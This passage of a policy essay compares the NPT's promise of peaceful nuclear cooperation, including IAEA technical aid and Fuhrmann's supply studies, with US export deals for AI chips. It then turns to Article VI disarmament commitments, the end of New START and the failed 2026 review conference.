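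Tanzania went through these stages in the 1990s with a project against the tsetse fly on Unguja, the main island of Zanzibar. The fly spread a wasting disease among the island's cattle. By 1993 insecticide had reduced the number of flies without eliminating them, and Tanzania turned to the IAEA for help eradicating the rest with sterile males. A female tsetse usually mates only once, and if the male is sterile she has no young. With the agency's money, equipment and training, an institute on the mainland bred flies in huge numbers and sterilised the males with gamma rays. Light aircraft released about eight million sterile males over the island between 1994 and 1997. Trappers caught the last wild fly in September 1996.

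Tanzania voted against the NPT in 1968, joined the IAEA in 1976 and joined the treaty only in 1991. For the fifteen years between joining the two, it was eligible for technical cooperation without having accepted the treaty's obligations, which makes such help a weak reason to join the treaty.

### Who pays for it

IAEA members have to pay into the agency's regular budget, which covers most of the cost of inspections. Technical cooperation depends mainly on a separate fund with voluntary contributions. Each year the agency sets a target for the fund and suggests a share for every member, with larger shares for richer countries.

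The IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025) puts the fund's target for that year at €96 million and payments at €91.2 million, or 95 per cent. Of 177 members, 111 paid their whole share, 16 paid part of it and 50 paid nothing. The five nuclear-weapon states together contributed €47.3 million, slightly more than half of all payments. Cameroon gave over five times its share of €11,520, while Spain, whose share was almost €2 million, paid nothing that year. According to AllMind, the fund had received €70.6 million by the end of October 2025, or 72.1 per cent of that year's target, which implies a target of about €98 million.

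Some governments also finance particular projects outside the fund. Including this money and some smaller items of income, the programme had €135.4 million available in 2024. That is an average of around €900,000 for each of the about 150 countries and territories it serves, while a large power reactor costs several billion euros.

### Whether treaty members receive more

Individual governments and their companies supply reactors and fuel, usually under a bilateral nuclear cooperation agreement. If suppliers had treated the help promised in Article IV as a reward for joining the NPT, members should have signed more of these agreements than non-members.

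Fuhrmann tested this in his 2008 doctoral dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, using more than 2,000 agreements from 1950 to 2000. He paired each supplier with each possible recipient in each year, which gave him almost 141,000 observations, and recorded whether the two had signed an agreement. He used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome when the other factors stay the same.

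| Characteristic of the recipient or pair | Yearly chance of an agreement without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient belongs to the NPT | 0.40% | 0.32% |
| Military alliance between the two | 0.34% | 0.67% |
| Recipient is pursuing nuclear weapons | 0.34% | 0.52% |

NPT membership appeared to make an agreement slightly less likely. Across all the pairs, that meant about nine agreements a year instead of eleven. An alliance with the supplier nearly doubled the chance of an agreement, and even states that were trying to build the bomb had a higher chance of getting one. Fuhrmann suggests that the nuclear-weapon states have not kept their commitment to supply treaty members, though he warns against reading too much into the result.

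Fuhrmann's own figures justify the warning. In a second version of his analysis, he treated a pair of states as cooperating for fifteen years after they signed an agreement, the typical life of one. The effect of NPT membership then reversed, and members' odds of cooperation were about 50 per cent higher than those of non-members. He describes the two sets of results as virtually identical and does not discuss the reversal.

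Dates also distort both versions. No country could join the NPT before 1968, so the first version partly compares the treaty's members with recipients of the 1950s and 1960s, when the United States was promoting civilian reactors abroad under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Between 1970 and 1991 alone, the effect of membership is close to zero. The second version still counts a 1965 agreement in 1975, by which time the recipient may have joined the treaty for other reasons, and this inflates the members' score. The safest conclusion is that membership made no reliable difference to how many agreements a country signed.

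Signing an agreement did not guarantee delivery either. Iran received an American research reactor in the 1960s and joined the NPT in 1970. In 1975 it signed a trade deal with the United States that included eight power reactors for $6.4 billion. The two governments then argued for years about whether Iran could extract plutonium from the used fuel without American consent. They reached a tentative compromise in January 1978, but the revolution followed a year later and the United States never delivered the reactors. Fuhrmann interprets American documents as showing that Washington wanted to strengthen an ally against the Soviet Union, and that Iran's NPT signature did little to calm officials who worried about where the technology might lead.

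The journal version, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009), gives the same explanation. Suppliers help their allies, the enemies of their enemies, and, if they are democracies, other democracies. Fuhrmann found very little sign that non-proliferation norms guided them.

Gibbons (2019), in *Supply to Deny*, disagrees about the value of the offer. After India's nuclear test in 1974, most major suppliers began to require that buyers accept non-proliferation agreements. Gibbons studied how governments decided whether to join such agreements and concluded that the prospect of nuclear technology was effective in persuading them. Indonesia, Japan and Egypt, among others, joined the NPT partly for this reason.

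Her conclusion can be true even if Fuhrmann is right about what members received, because the hope of a reactor can lead a government to join the treaty decades before construction starts. Egypt ratified the NPT in 1981, and construction of its first power reactor, which it is buying from Russia, began in 2022. Once suppliers refuse to sell to non-members, membership is also worth having for a state that has no guarantee of a sale. Case studies cannot show how many governments would have joined anyway, but they are better evidence of motives than a count of agreements.

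### Help that may have assisted bomb programmes

Suppliers had a reason besides cost to limit their help, which was that it might aid a weapons programme. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) examined whether countries that received technical cooperation projects from the IAEA since 1972 were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. They hypothesised that some projects make a weapons programme cheaper. They found a statistically significant association, which they also judge substantial, for projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of work from mining uranium to handling used fuel.

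The result gives no reason to suspect a cancer clinic or a tsetse project. It also does not prove that the fuel-cycle projects led governments to pursue weapons, because a government that already wants a bomb has an obvious motive to ask for this kind of help. Only about a dozen governments have pursued nuclear weapons since 1972, so a few countries can shift the estimate.

Fuhrmann goes further in *Spreading Temptation*, arguing from evidence on bilateral agreements that even training scientists makes the spread of weapons more likely, and that no civilian assistance is "proliferation-proof". Hymans (2011) doubts this, at least for developing countries. He argues that cooperation with foreigners often hampers a country's capacity to build weapons, partly because it strengthens the position of the scientists a weapons programme depends on.

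*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* offers a third view, that civilian programmes have seldom led to weapons largely because governments feared they would and acted to prevent it. If so, the long record of harmless reactors doesn't justify dropping the precautions. Some of what recipients complain about, namely the conditions and refusals, would also have made it safe to offer them help at all.

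### The complaint and the suppliers' reply

The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries that formed outside the Cold War blocs, has long complained that trade restrictions obstruct its members' right to peaceful technology. According to SIPRI, the Group of 77 also complains that the IAEA divides its resources unevenly between security work and promoting peaceful uses. Developing countries particularly object that members must pay for inspections, while contributions to aid are voluntary.

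The agency's accounts partly support this complaint. The target for the technical cooperation fund rose by about 14 per cent between 2016 and 2024, while consumer prices in the euro area rose by about a quarter, so the target fell in real terms. However, the programme's total resources grew by a third. Slightly less than half of the increase came from contributions for particular projects, which rose by more than 80 per cent. Some of these contributions came from recipients topping up their own projects, and much of the rest came from donors, who could choose what to support.

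Compulsory payment might not have solved the problem. nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) reports that the United States and China, which together are due to pay 45 per cent of the regular budget, have increasingly paid late. In June 2026 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations without significant payments soon. According to AllMind, overdue contributions had reached about €135 million in late 2025, as much as the technical cooperation programme had in total for 2024. Both countries paid almost 99 per cent of their voluntary shares in 2024.

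Suppliers reply that controls help trade, because a seller who trusts the buyer's safeguards is more willing to sell. In the speech *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*, Ford (2018), a US assistant secretary of state, presented the programme as a benefit that developing countries receive because of the non-proliferation regime. Western governments have also argued that nobody has shown that export controls measurably affect development, and cite studies in which countries that adopt such controls trade more in advanced goods.

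That last argument is weak because countries that already trade heavily in advanced goods have more reason to adopt export controls, so the trade may lead to the controls rather than the other way around. The complaint has gaps too. SIPRI considers suppliers' restrictions one obstacle among many, and often a smaller one than sanctions. It wants an assessment of how well the existing channels for sharing technology work, which delegates had done little to provide even as they argued over the UN's peaceful-uses resolutions.

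Donors have responded to some of the discontent. At the NPT's 2022 review conference, a group of states began a Sustained Dialogue on Peaceful Uses. The dialogue spent its first year on water, health and climate change. The European Union's members and Commission contributed more than €26 million to technical cooperation in 2025, and the EU has asked the agency to choose its projects more strictly and show their results more clearly.

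### What the promise was worth

The aid was a small return for giving up nuclear weapons. It has done good in places like Zanzibar, but €900,000 a year would not persuade a government with serious military ambitions, and a country could get the money without joining the treaty.

The legal entitlement was worth more, especially to states that could afford a nuclear industry. It protected their domestic programs. Japan built enrichment and reprocessing plants under safeguards, and other parties that disliked this could not call it a violation. The entitlement was much weaker against foreign suppliers, since no country could use Article IV to force a sale. But a treaty party that refused a sale needed to explain why, and the refused state could demand an explanation at the next review conference by citing text the supplier's own government had ratified. The Non-Aligned Movement has made this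 demand for decades, on the premise that the promise is binding.

No American chip rule contains a comparable right. A Malaysian company that wants accelerators for a hospital network can apply for a licence, and BIS may well grant it, but neither the company nor its government can cite an obligation to supply peaceful users. BIS can also narrow or withdraw the exemptions in the November 2026 rule. Washington does offer chips to some countries through export packages and bilateral deals, but it negotiates the terms with each country and has no obligation to make an offer.

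## Export packages and bilateral deals for chips

Since 2025 the United States has licensed or provisionally promised well over a million advanced chips to countries whose purchases it controls. In return it has sought investment, stricter export controls and weaker ties to China. Any comparison with the NPT has to account for these offers, because a country that can buy all the chips it needs may not care whether it has a right to them.

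### The cap a government could double

The AI Diffusion Rule came closest to a standing offer, since any middle-tier government could seek an agreement to double its country's chip cap. Every middle-tier country had the same basic cap of about 50,000 H100s, or roughly one chip for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 180 in Switzerland. The Carnegie Endowment expected India to reach its cap quickly and recommended raising it.

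An agreement would not have moved a country into the group of close allies, and the rule had no procedure for joining that group. Carnegie wanted Washington to announce that countries could move up, partly to counter the impression that the United States meant to exclude the Global South permanently. But it advised against specifying the required reforms, so that American negotiators would keep their leverage. A government deciding whether to rewrite its export laws would have preferred to know in advance which reforms were required.

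BIS dropped the rule in May 2025, before the caps applied, so no government ever doubled its allowance. The administration turned to separate deals. Carnegie had seen some merit in such deals because Washington could use them, for instance, to press the Gulf states to stop investing in Chinese AI and chip companies. But it also warned that the State and Commerce departments lacked the staff to negotiate dozens of deals at once, and that they might trade away a strategic technology for something minor, such as extra purchases of American soybeans. Biden administration officials had spent months helping to arrange a single deal between Microsoft and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and had failed to reach a broader agreement with the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

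### The bargain with the United Arab Emirates

The broader agreement came in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. The UAE agreed to align its rules against diversion with American ones, and to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. Reuters reported that in return the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies with data centres in the UAE. G42 had earlier helped make the agreement possible by removing equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei and selling its stakes in Chinese firms.

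The chips arrived more slowly than these figures suggested. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, about a third of G42's reported annual share. The department attached security and reporting requirements but described them only in general terms.

*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, which BIS published in the Federal Register in July 2026, lists buyers in the UAE that need no licence. The list includes Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, and eight American companies and their subsidiaries, among them Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. The law firm Steptoe notes in *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* that G42 and its affiliate Core42 are the only Emirati companies listed, and that their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice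 otherwise. To keep it, they must either become American companies by that date or apply again.

Suppose four organisations in Abu Dhabi each want a thousand accelerators for ordinary civilian work. A government health agency and Microsoft's subsidiary can order them at once, and the subsidiary's approval has no end date. G42 can order them now but cannot be sure of a second batch in the summer of 2027. A state-owned oil company has to wait, because the government's exemption does not cover state-owned corporations. The seller can apply for a licence, or the oil company can ask BIS to add it to the list. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS bases the decision on American security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's record of compliance.

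The same rule moved the UAE into A:5, a favoured country group whose members did not need licences for advanced chips at the time. BIS wrote an exception to keep the licence requirement for Emirati buyers outside the list.

BIS also gave reasons for treating the UAE better. Other governments could match some of them, such as an effective export control system and cooperation with an American export control officer stationed in the country. They would find it much harder to match two others that BIS mentioned, Emirati investment of more than $1 trillion in the United States and the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The Jerusalem Post's headline, *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*, presents the chips as a reward for that help. Freifeld (2026), in the Reuters report *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*,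 also points to the revenue that American technology companies can expect.

The UAE benefited from the deal, which gave it easier access to satellites and military equipment as well as chips. But the rule gives the Emirati government no way to make the United States keep it in place. BIS can withdraw the rule without prior notice, as it can any of its chip rules.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia's chips go mainly to Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns. In May 2025, Nvidia announced that it would supply Humain with several hundred thousand chips over five years. That November, the United States gave Humain an authorisation the same size as G42's, on similar conditions. The day before, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had promised at the White House to raise Saudi investment in the United States to almost $1 trillion. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands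 Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 megawatts in Humain's expansion are for an American customer the companies have not named.

The terms of Qatar's deal are less certain because Washington has not published them. *Qatar's 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), a post on the blog of the software company iFynx, puts the total at up to 300,000 chips through 2028, with 100,000 for the Qatari company Qai and 200,000 for American-managed data centres.

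If these figures are right, American companies will use most of the chips in all three countries: four-fifths in the UAE, two-thirds in Qatar and about three-fifths of the new Saudi capacity. The hosts supply land, electricity and capital. They earn income from the data centres and gain some computing power of their own, though much less than the headline figures.

### A menu for other buyers

Most governments do not have a trillion dollars to invest. The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, is meant to reach more of them. In *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), the International Trade Administration asks American-led groups of companies to assemble "full-stack" packages containing everything from chips and data storage to models, cybersecurity and applications. The Commerce Department designates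 the packages it approves, and American officials then present this "menu", as the department calls it, to foreign buyers.

Designation mainly benefits the seller. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) lists the benefits as priority in government advocacy and licence reviews, and referrals for federal financing. A buyer might gain indirectly, through a quicker licence or a cheaper loan. The buyer still has to agree a price with the consortium, and if exports to its country need a licence, BIS can still refuse one. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) says the packages cannot include Chinese companies or technology, so a ministry that wants to run a Chinese model on American chips will have to arrange that itself.

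The programme has moved slowly. Commerce opened the call for proposals in April 2026 and closed it at the end of June. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reported 78 applications on 6 July, almost a year after the executive order, and officials still had to review them. A second scheme, in which companies would form a group in response to a particular foreign order, was still listed as "coming soon" on the programme's website.

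### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) describes the goal as a coalition of trusted partners that can compete with China in the AI supply chain. Pax Silica looks more like a treaty than the Gulf deals do, because its members sign a common declaration. Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) lists Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom as the original signatories alongside the United States. Ten more countries joined at a second summit in June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and The National (2026) put the membership at 24 countries.

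Pax Silica members promise cooperation in general terms. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) says that the European Union's signature commits it to work with partners on AI and secure supply chains, and that the Commission expects better coordination and new business opportunities in return. In a second declaration, also from June 2026, nearly three dozen countries went further into domestic policy and committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The State Department has also announced a "Pax Pass" for partners that ship AI supply chain products through Panama.

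Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration at the first summit, but its membership did not exempt it from chip controls. Eleven months later, BIS made it one of five countries that newly need licences for advanced chips (Morrison Foerster). This suggests that membership offers less than some commentators thought when debating what India could gain from joining. They saw Pax Silica as a "club" whose insiders would control the chokepoints of chip production (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

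### H200s for China

The case-by-case review that BIS introduced for China in January 2026 covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its own memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so its TPP is also 15,824. AMD's MI325X performs about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 20,912 (1,307 × 16), just under the limit. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are well above that limit.

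The Bureau of Industry and Security attached conditions to sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, most of which protect American customers. The exporter must show that the sales will not delay American orders or use factory capacity needed to fill them. For each product, it may ship to China and Macau at most half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen customers who use the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment.

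President Trump announced in December 2025 that the government would take a 25 per cent fee, as JD Supra recounts. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the administration collects the money as a tariff on imports. This works because only chips exported from the United States qualify for case-by-case review. Under the January rule, a direct shipment from Taiwan to China still faced a presumption of denial. An H200 made in Taiwan therefore has to travel to the United States, where the importer pays the tariff and the laboratory does its test, before it can go to China.

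Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the sales by saying they would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (Arab News, 2026) summarises documents that a congressional committee released in November. The documents show that American companies asked within six months to send more than 3.4 million chips to Chinese groups. BIS approved 879,868, including some for companies that the Pentagon believed had links to the Chinese military. The approved total is about seventeen times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed Poland in three years, although some of the chips may have been weaker than an H100.

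Far fewer reached their buyers, because Beijing imposed its own import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries, in August, to the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent. Each company was understood to have an American allowance of up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November some 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, but its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, then announced, without explaining why, that shipments had stopped and no more were currently planned. The rule was still in force at that point, but there was hardly any trade under it.

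Beijing wants to reduce its dependence on American technology and would probably have restricted imports whatever terms Washington offered, but the terms gave it another reason to do so. In April 2025 the United States halted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, and let them resume three months later. A Chinese company that builds its business on H200s has to expect that sales could be halted again.

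### Compared with a treaty right

| | Open to | Binding on the supplier | Terms | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article IV of the NPT | Every party | Yes, but with no set amount | One text for all | As long as the state remains a party |
| AI Diffusion Rule agreement | Middle-tier governments | Never tested | Same doubling, separate negotiations | Repealed before use |
| UAE list | Government agencies and ten named companies | Only until BIS amends it | Individually negotiated | April 2027 for the two Emirati companies, open-ended for the rest |
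| AI Exports Program | Buyers that American officials and companies approach | No | Contract by contract | At Washington's discretion |
| Pax Silica | Governments that sign | No promise of chips | Common declaration | At each member's discretion |
| January 2026 China rule | Chinese buyers that BIS approves | No | Published criteria | Until BIS changes it |

Some of the American offers resemble a treaty more than others. The AI Diffusion Rule would have made the same offer to most of the world's governments, and the China rule at least has published criteria. The UAE received by far the most generous access, on terms that no other government can claim.

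All of these packages and deals leave the final decision to the United States. Even a buyer with a licence has limited security, because American regulations allow BIS to revise, suspend or revoke it without notice. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty cannot force a sale either, but the United States cannot repeal it on its own, and a party that loses a supplier keeps its right to peaceful nuclear energy.

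### Whether delivery matters more than the right

A defender of the deals can reply that Article IV is a poor standard for judging them. Iran joined the NPT and ordered eight American reactors but received none, while the UAE is filling data centres with chips to which it has no treaty right. Nvidia's licensed sales to an embargoed country in one quarter were more than ten times the worldwide funding of the IAEA's technical cooperation programme in 2024. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, similarly argues that investment and enterprise are the surest way to spread prosperity.

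Comparing chip sales with IAEA assistance is unfair, since the agency gives its help away or charges very little, and Nvidia does not. Reactor sales are a better comparison, and they support the defender's point differently, because Fuhrmann found that suppliers favoured their allies and that NPT membership made no reliable difference. Suppliers transferred most nuclear technology for commercial and strategic reasons, and they now export chips for the same reasons.

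Critics object that such a system rewards wealth and alignment with the United States, and BIS's own reasons for favouring the UAE support this objection. Tanzania could get IAEA help fighting tsetse flies without offering a military base or a trillion dollars in return, but it has no comparable way to obtain accelerators on easy terms. The AI Exports Program might provide one if the promised financing materialises.

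The charge about alignment needs qualifying, though, because BIS also approved hundreds of thousands of chips for China. China and the UAE both have bargaining power, China from the size of its market and the UAE from its capital and location. Countries without it do badly under this system even when they are friendly. An Article IV right does not depend on bargaining power, although a country still needs money to use it.

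The lack of a lasting commitment also hurts a chip buyer more than a reactor buyer. A reactor can run for forty years or longer, while an accelerator falls behind newer models within about five. Chips already in a data centre keep working if American policy changes, but a country that wants to keep up must return to Washington every few years, and the terms may differ each time.

### What China offers instead

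How much a government will give for American chips depends on its alternatives. Chips are the weakest part of what China offers. Huawei tried in 2025 to sell small numbers of its Ascend accelerators in the Gulf and South-East Asia, but Chinese companies want more computing power than they can easily get, which leaves little to export. BIS also warned in May 2025 that anyone who used Ascend chips risked breaking US export law, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without a licence. That month a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project with 3,000 Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the statement a day later.

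Chinese AI models are much easier to obtain. Companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish the weights of many of their models, and anyone can download them, usually free of charge, and run them on their own computers. A university in Nairobi can get the same model as a bank in São Paulo without an agreement with Beijing, and nobody can take it back. In these respects, an open-weight model is closer to a treaty right than anything Washington offers, although no company is obliged to publish its next model.

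The university still needs hardware, but running a model for a few thousand users takes a tiny fraction of the chips needed to train one. A country that mainly wants AI services can meet much of its need with Chinese models and a modest number of accelerators. The UAE wants to host some of the world's largest data centres, which require far more chips, so it has to negotiate with Washington.

China has also courted governments that want a say in how AI is governed. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, with more than 140 co-sponsors, on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Neither initiative obliges China to supply anyone with chips, but unlike the American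 deals, both address the complaint that excluded countries have no forum.

The Carnegie Endowment warned that Washington could overestimate the appeal of its chips. If American negotiators ask too much of governments that do not share Silicon Valley's enthusiasm for AI, they may get no deal and lose customers to China. Tighter restrictions could also give other countries a reason to help Chinese chipmakers improve. That improvement would take years, and until then the American offer keeps most of its value for governments that need tens of thousands of chips.

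## Disarmament pledges, security assurances and neighbours' restraint

A government that wants chips or a reactor can choose among suppliers, but no supplier can provide other countries' restraint. The NPT offered its non-nuclear members two kinds of restraint. The five nuclear-weapon states promised to negotiate towards giving up their arsenals, and every other member promised its neighbours that it would never build nuclear weapons. Governments have argued over the disarmament promise for half a century. The promise between neighbours gets less attention, although it probably did more to make the treaty tolerable.

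### An "imperfect obligation"

Article VI commits each party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament, which would also cover conventional forces. It lists no measures and sets no deadline.

The joint American and Soviet draft of August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in its preamble. Mexico's ambassador in Geneva, Jorge Castañeda, proposed an article on it the following month. The Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-First Meeting* (1967) records his proposal that each nuclear-weapon state negotiate "with all speed and perseverance" on a test ban, an end to the manufacture of nuclear weapons, and the elimination of stockpiles and of the means to deliver them. Castañeda accepted that the nuclear powers could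 not promise to reach agreement, but he thought they could promise to try. He called this an "imperfect obligation" because there would be no sanction for breaking it. The next speaker, Adrian Fisher of the United States, defended an anti-missile system that Washington had announced the day before.

The final text left out Castañeda's list and placed the duty on all parties, so Mexico has to pursue disarmament talks just as the United States does. Harries (2015), in *Disarmament as Politics*, explains why stronger proposals failed. India and Sweden wanted a package deal that tied non-proliferation to a test ban, an end to the production of bomb material, and arms cuts. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom answered that no treaty was possible on those terms. Sweden conceded the point late in the negotiations, but India never did. Sweden also tried and failed to make a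 lack of progress on disarmament an explicit ground for withdrawal.

Harries argues that most non-nuclear governments settled for a vague promise because the spread of the bomb threatened them more than the treaty's unfairness did. They still had to justify the treaty at home. In March 1967 Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, told the Soviet ambassador how hard it was to get nations to "sign on to third-class nuclear status". Franz Josef Strauss, a leading West German conservative, called the treaty "a new Versailles". Article VI at least let governments tell their voters that the inequality was temporary.

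### The World Court and the thirteen steps

Article VI's wording left open whether a nuclear power could comply just by attending talks. In 1996 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons. Its judges disagreed about much of the question, but Timerbaev notes that they agreed unanimously that states must negotiate in good faith and bring the negotiations to a conclusion. Fifty years of talks without results would be hard to defend under that standard.

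The opinion is not binding. In *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2007), Christopher Ford, the American official who later praised the IAEA's technical aid, called the court's comments legally unfounded and argued that Article VI requires only the good-faith effort it mentions. The negotiating record supports his reading, since even Castañeda asked the nuclear powers only to try. But under that reading, a state that rejected every proposal to talk would still breach Article VI.

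In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had exploded 67 nuclear devices, asked the International Court of Justice to rule on whether the United Kingdom had broken Article VI. It could bring the case because the United Kingdom had accepted the court's general jurisdiction. The judges split eight to eight on whether a legal dispute had existed when the islands filed their case, and the court's president used his casting vote to dismiss it. So no court has decided whether a particular country has broken Article VI.

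Non-nuclear states had more success getting the promise spelled out. At the 2000 review conference, the parties agreed on thirteen "practical steps". These included bringing the test-ban treaty into force, negotiating a ban on the production of fissile material for weapons within five years, and preserving the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences. The nuclear-weapon states also gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals.

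The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and its Senate has never approved the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Talks on fissile material had not begun when Harries wrote in 2015. The steps were political commitments, so no government could claim that abandoning one automatically broke the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### From 70,300 warheads to 12,187

The nuclear powers' record looks better when measured by warhead totals. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated) estimates that the world had about 70,300 warheads at the 1986 peak and 12,187 at the beginning of 2026, a fall of 83 per cent.

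It is less clear that the treaty contributed much to this reduction. Warhead numbers peaked eighteen years after the NPT opened for signature, and most of the reduction took place in the 1990s, when the United States and Russia no longer needed arsenals built for the Cold War. About 2,440 of the remaining warheads are retired and awaiting dismantlement. The other 9,745 are available for military use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier by SIPRI's count. The overall total has kept falling only because Russia and the United States still dismantle old warheads faster than nuclear-armed states add new ones. In *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), SIPRI expects this to reverse in the coming years.

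China is expanding its arsenal fastest and has about 620 warheads. The Pentagon has predicted that it will pass 1,000 by 2030, which would still be only about a quarter of the current US or Russian military stockpile. Britain raised the ceiling on its arsenal in 2021. In March 2026 President Macron announced that he had ordered an increase in France's arsenal and that France would stop publishing its size.

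### The end of New START

The last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, according to the Kyiv Independent. President Putin had offered in September 2025 to observe the limits for another year. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that President Trump called the offer a "good idea" but that his government never formally replied.

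The United States wanted a new agreement that would also cover Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refused to join talks, arguing that the two countries with by far the most warheads should cut first. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament a few days after the expiry that Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did.

Officials from the five nuclear-weapon states have also compared nuclear policies since 2010 in their own forum, the P5 process. They met in New York in October 2026 and published nothing about the meeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). The same week, an American official publicly accused China and Russia of secret nuclear tests.

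On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement included no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). That morning Trump had told Fox News that, in return for halting its build-up, China would want the United States to give up 2,000 weapons, and that this was "a hard thing" for him. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls the statement weaker than the one all five nuclear-weapon states made in 2022, which at least named a world without nuclear weapons as the goal.

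No arms negotiations are under way, yet Russia, the United States and China can each say they have offered something. Russia proposed keeping the New START limits, the United States proposed wider talks, and China says it will join once the others have made deep cuts. A promise to negotiate is easy to evade because negotiating takes at least two governments, and each can blame another for the lack of progress.

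### New York, May 2026

The latest review conference opened less than three months after New START expired. It ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as the conferences of 2015 and 2022 had. Elbahtimy (2026) points out in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that three consecutive conferences had never failed before.

*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) attributes the conference's failure mainly to one paragraph of the draft, which stated that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on the paragraph and Iran rejected it. Iran also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear facilities that the IAEA had been inspecting. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no prospect of consensus and never put the text to the delegates.

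Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the nuclear-weapon states' unwillingness to talk seriously about disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five states worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft, although they disagreed about almost everything else. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what was removed or weakened between the first draft and the last, including a successor to New START, a policy of never using nuclear weapons first, criticism of the expansion of arsenals, and the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. The United States also wanted to delete support for the test ban, but most of the other parties resisted and kept it in.

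This conference gives the sceptic's view some support. Many non-nuclear governments disliked the final draft, but its weakness on disarmament was not what stopped them from adopting it. Six of them, including Brazil, Egypt and Mexico, complained afterwards through a group called the New Agenda Coalition that they had been more flexible than the nuclear-weapon states, which suggests they had been prepared to settle for very little.

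Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear powers against assuming that others would keep their obligations regardless. The commentary published by BASIC goes further and predicts that another failure in 2031 would confirm that the bargain no longer holds. The New Agenda Coalition gave a similar warning in 2000, when it considered the whole regime to be in a "fraught state", and the treaty has lasted another 26 years.

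### Whether disarmament buys cooperation

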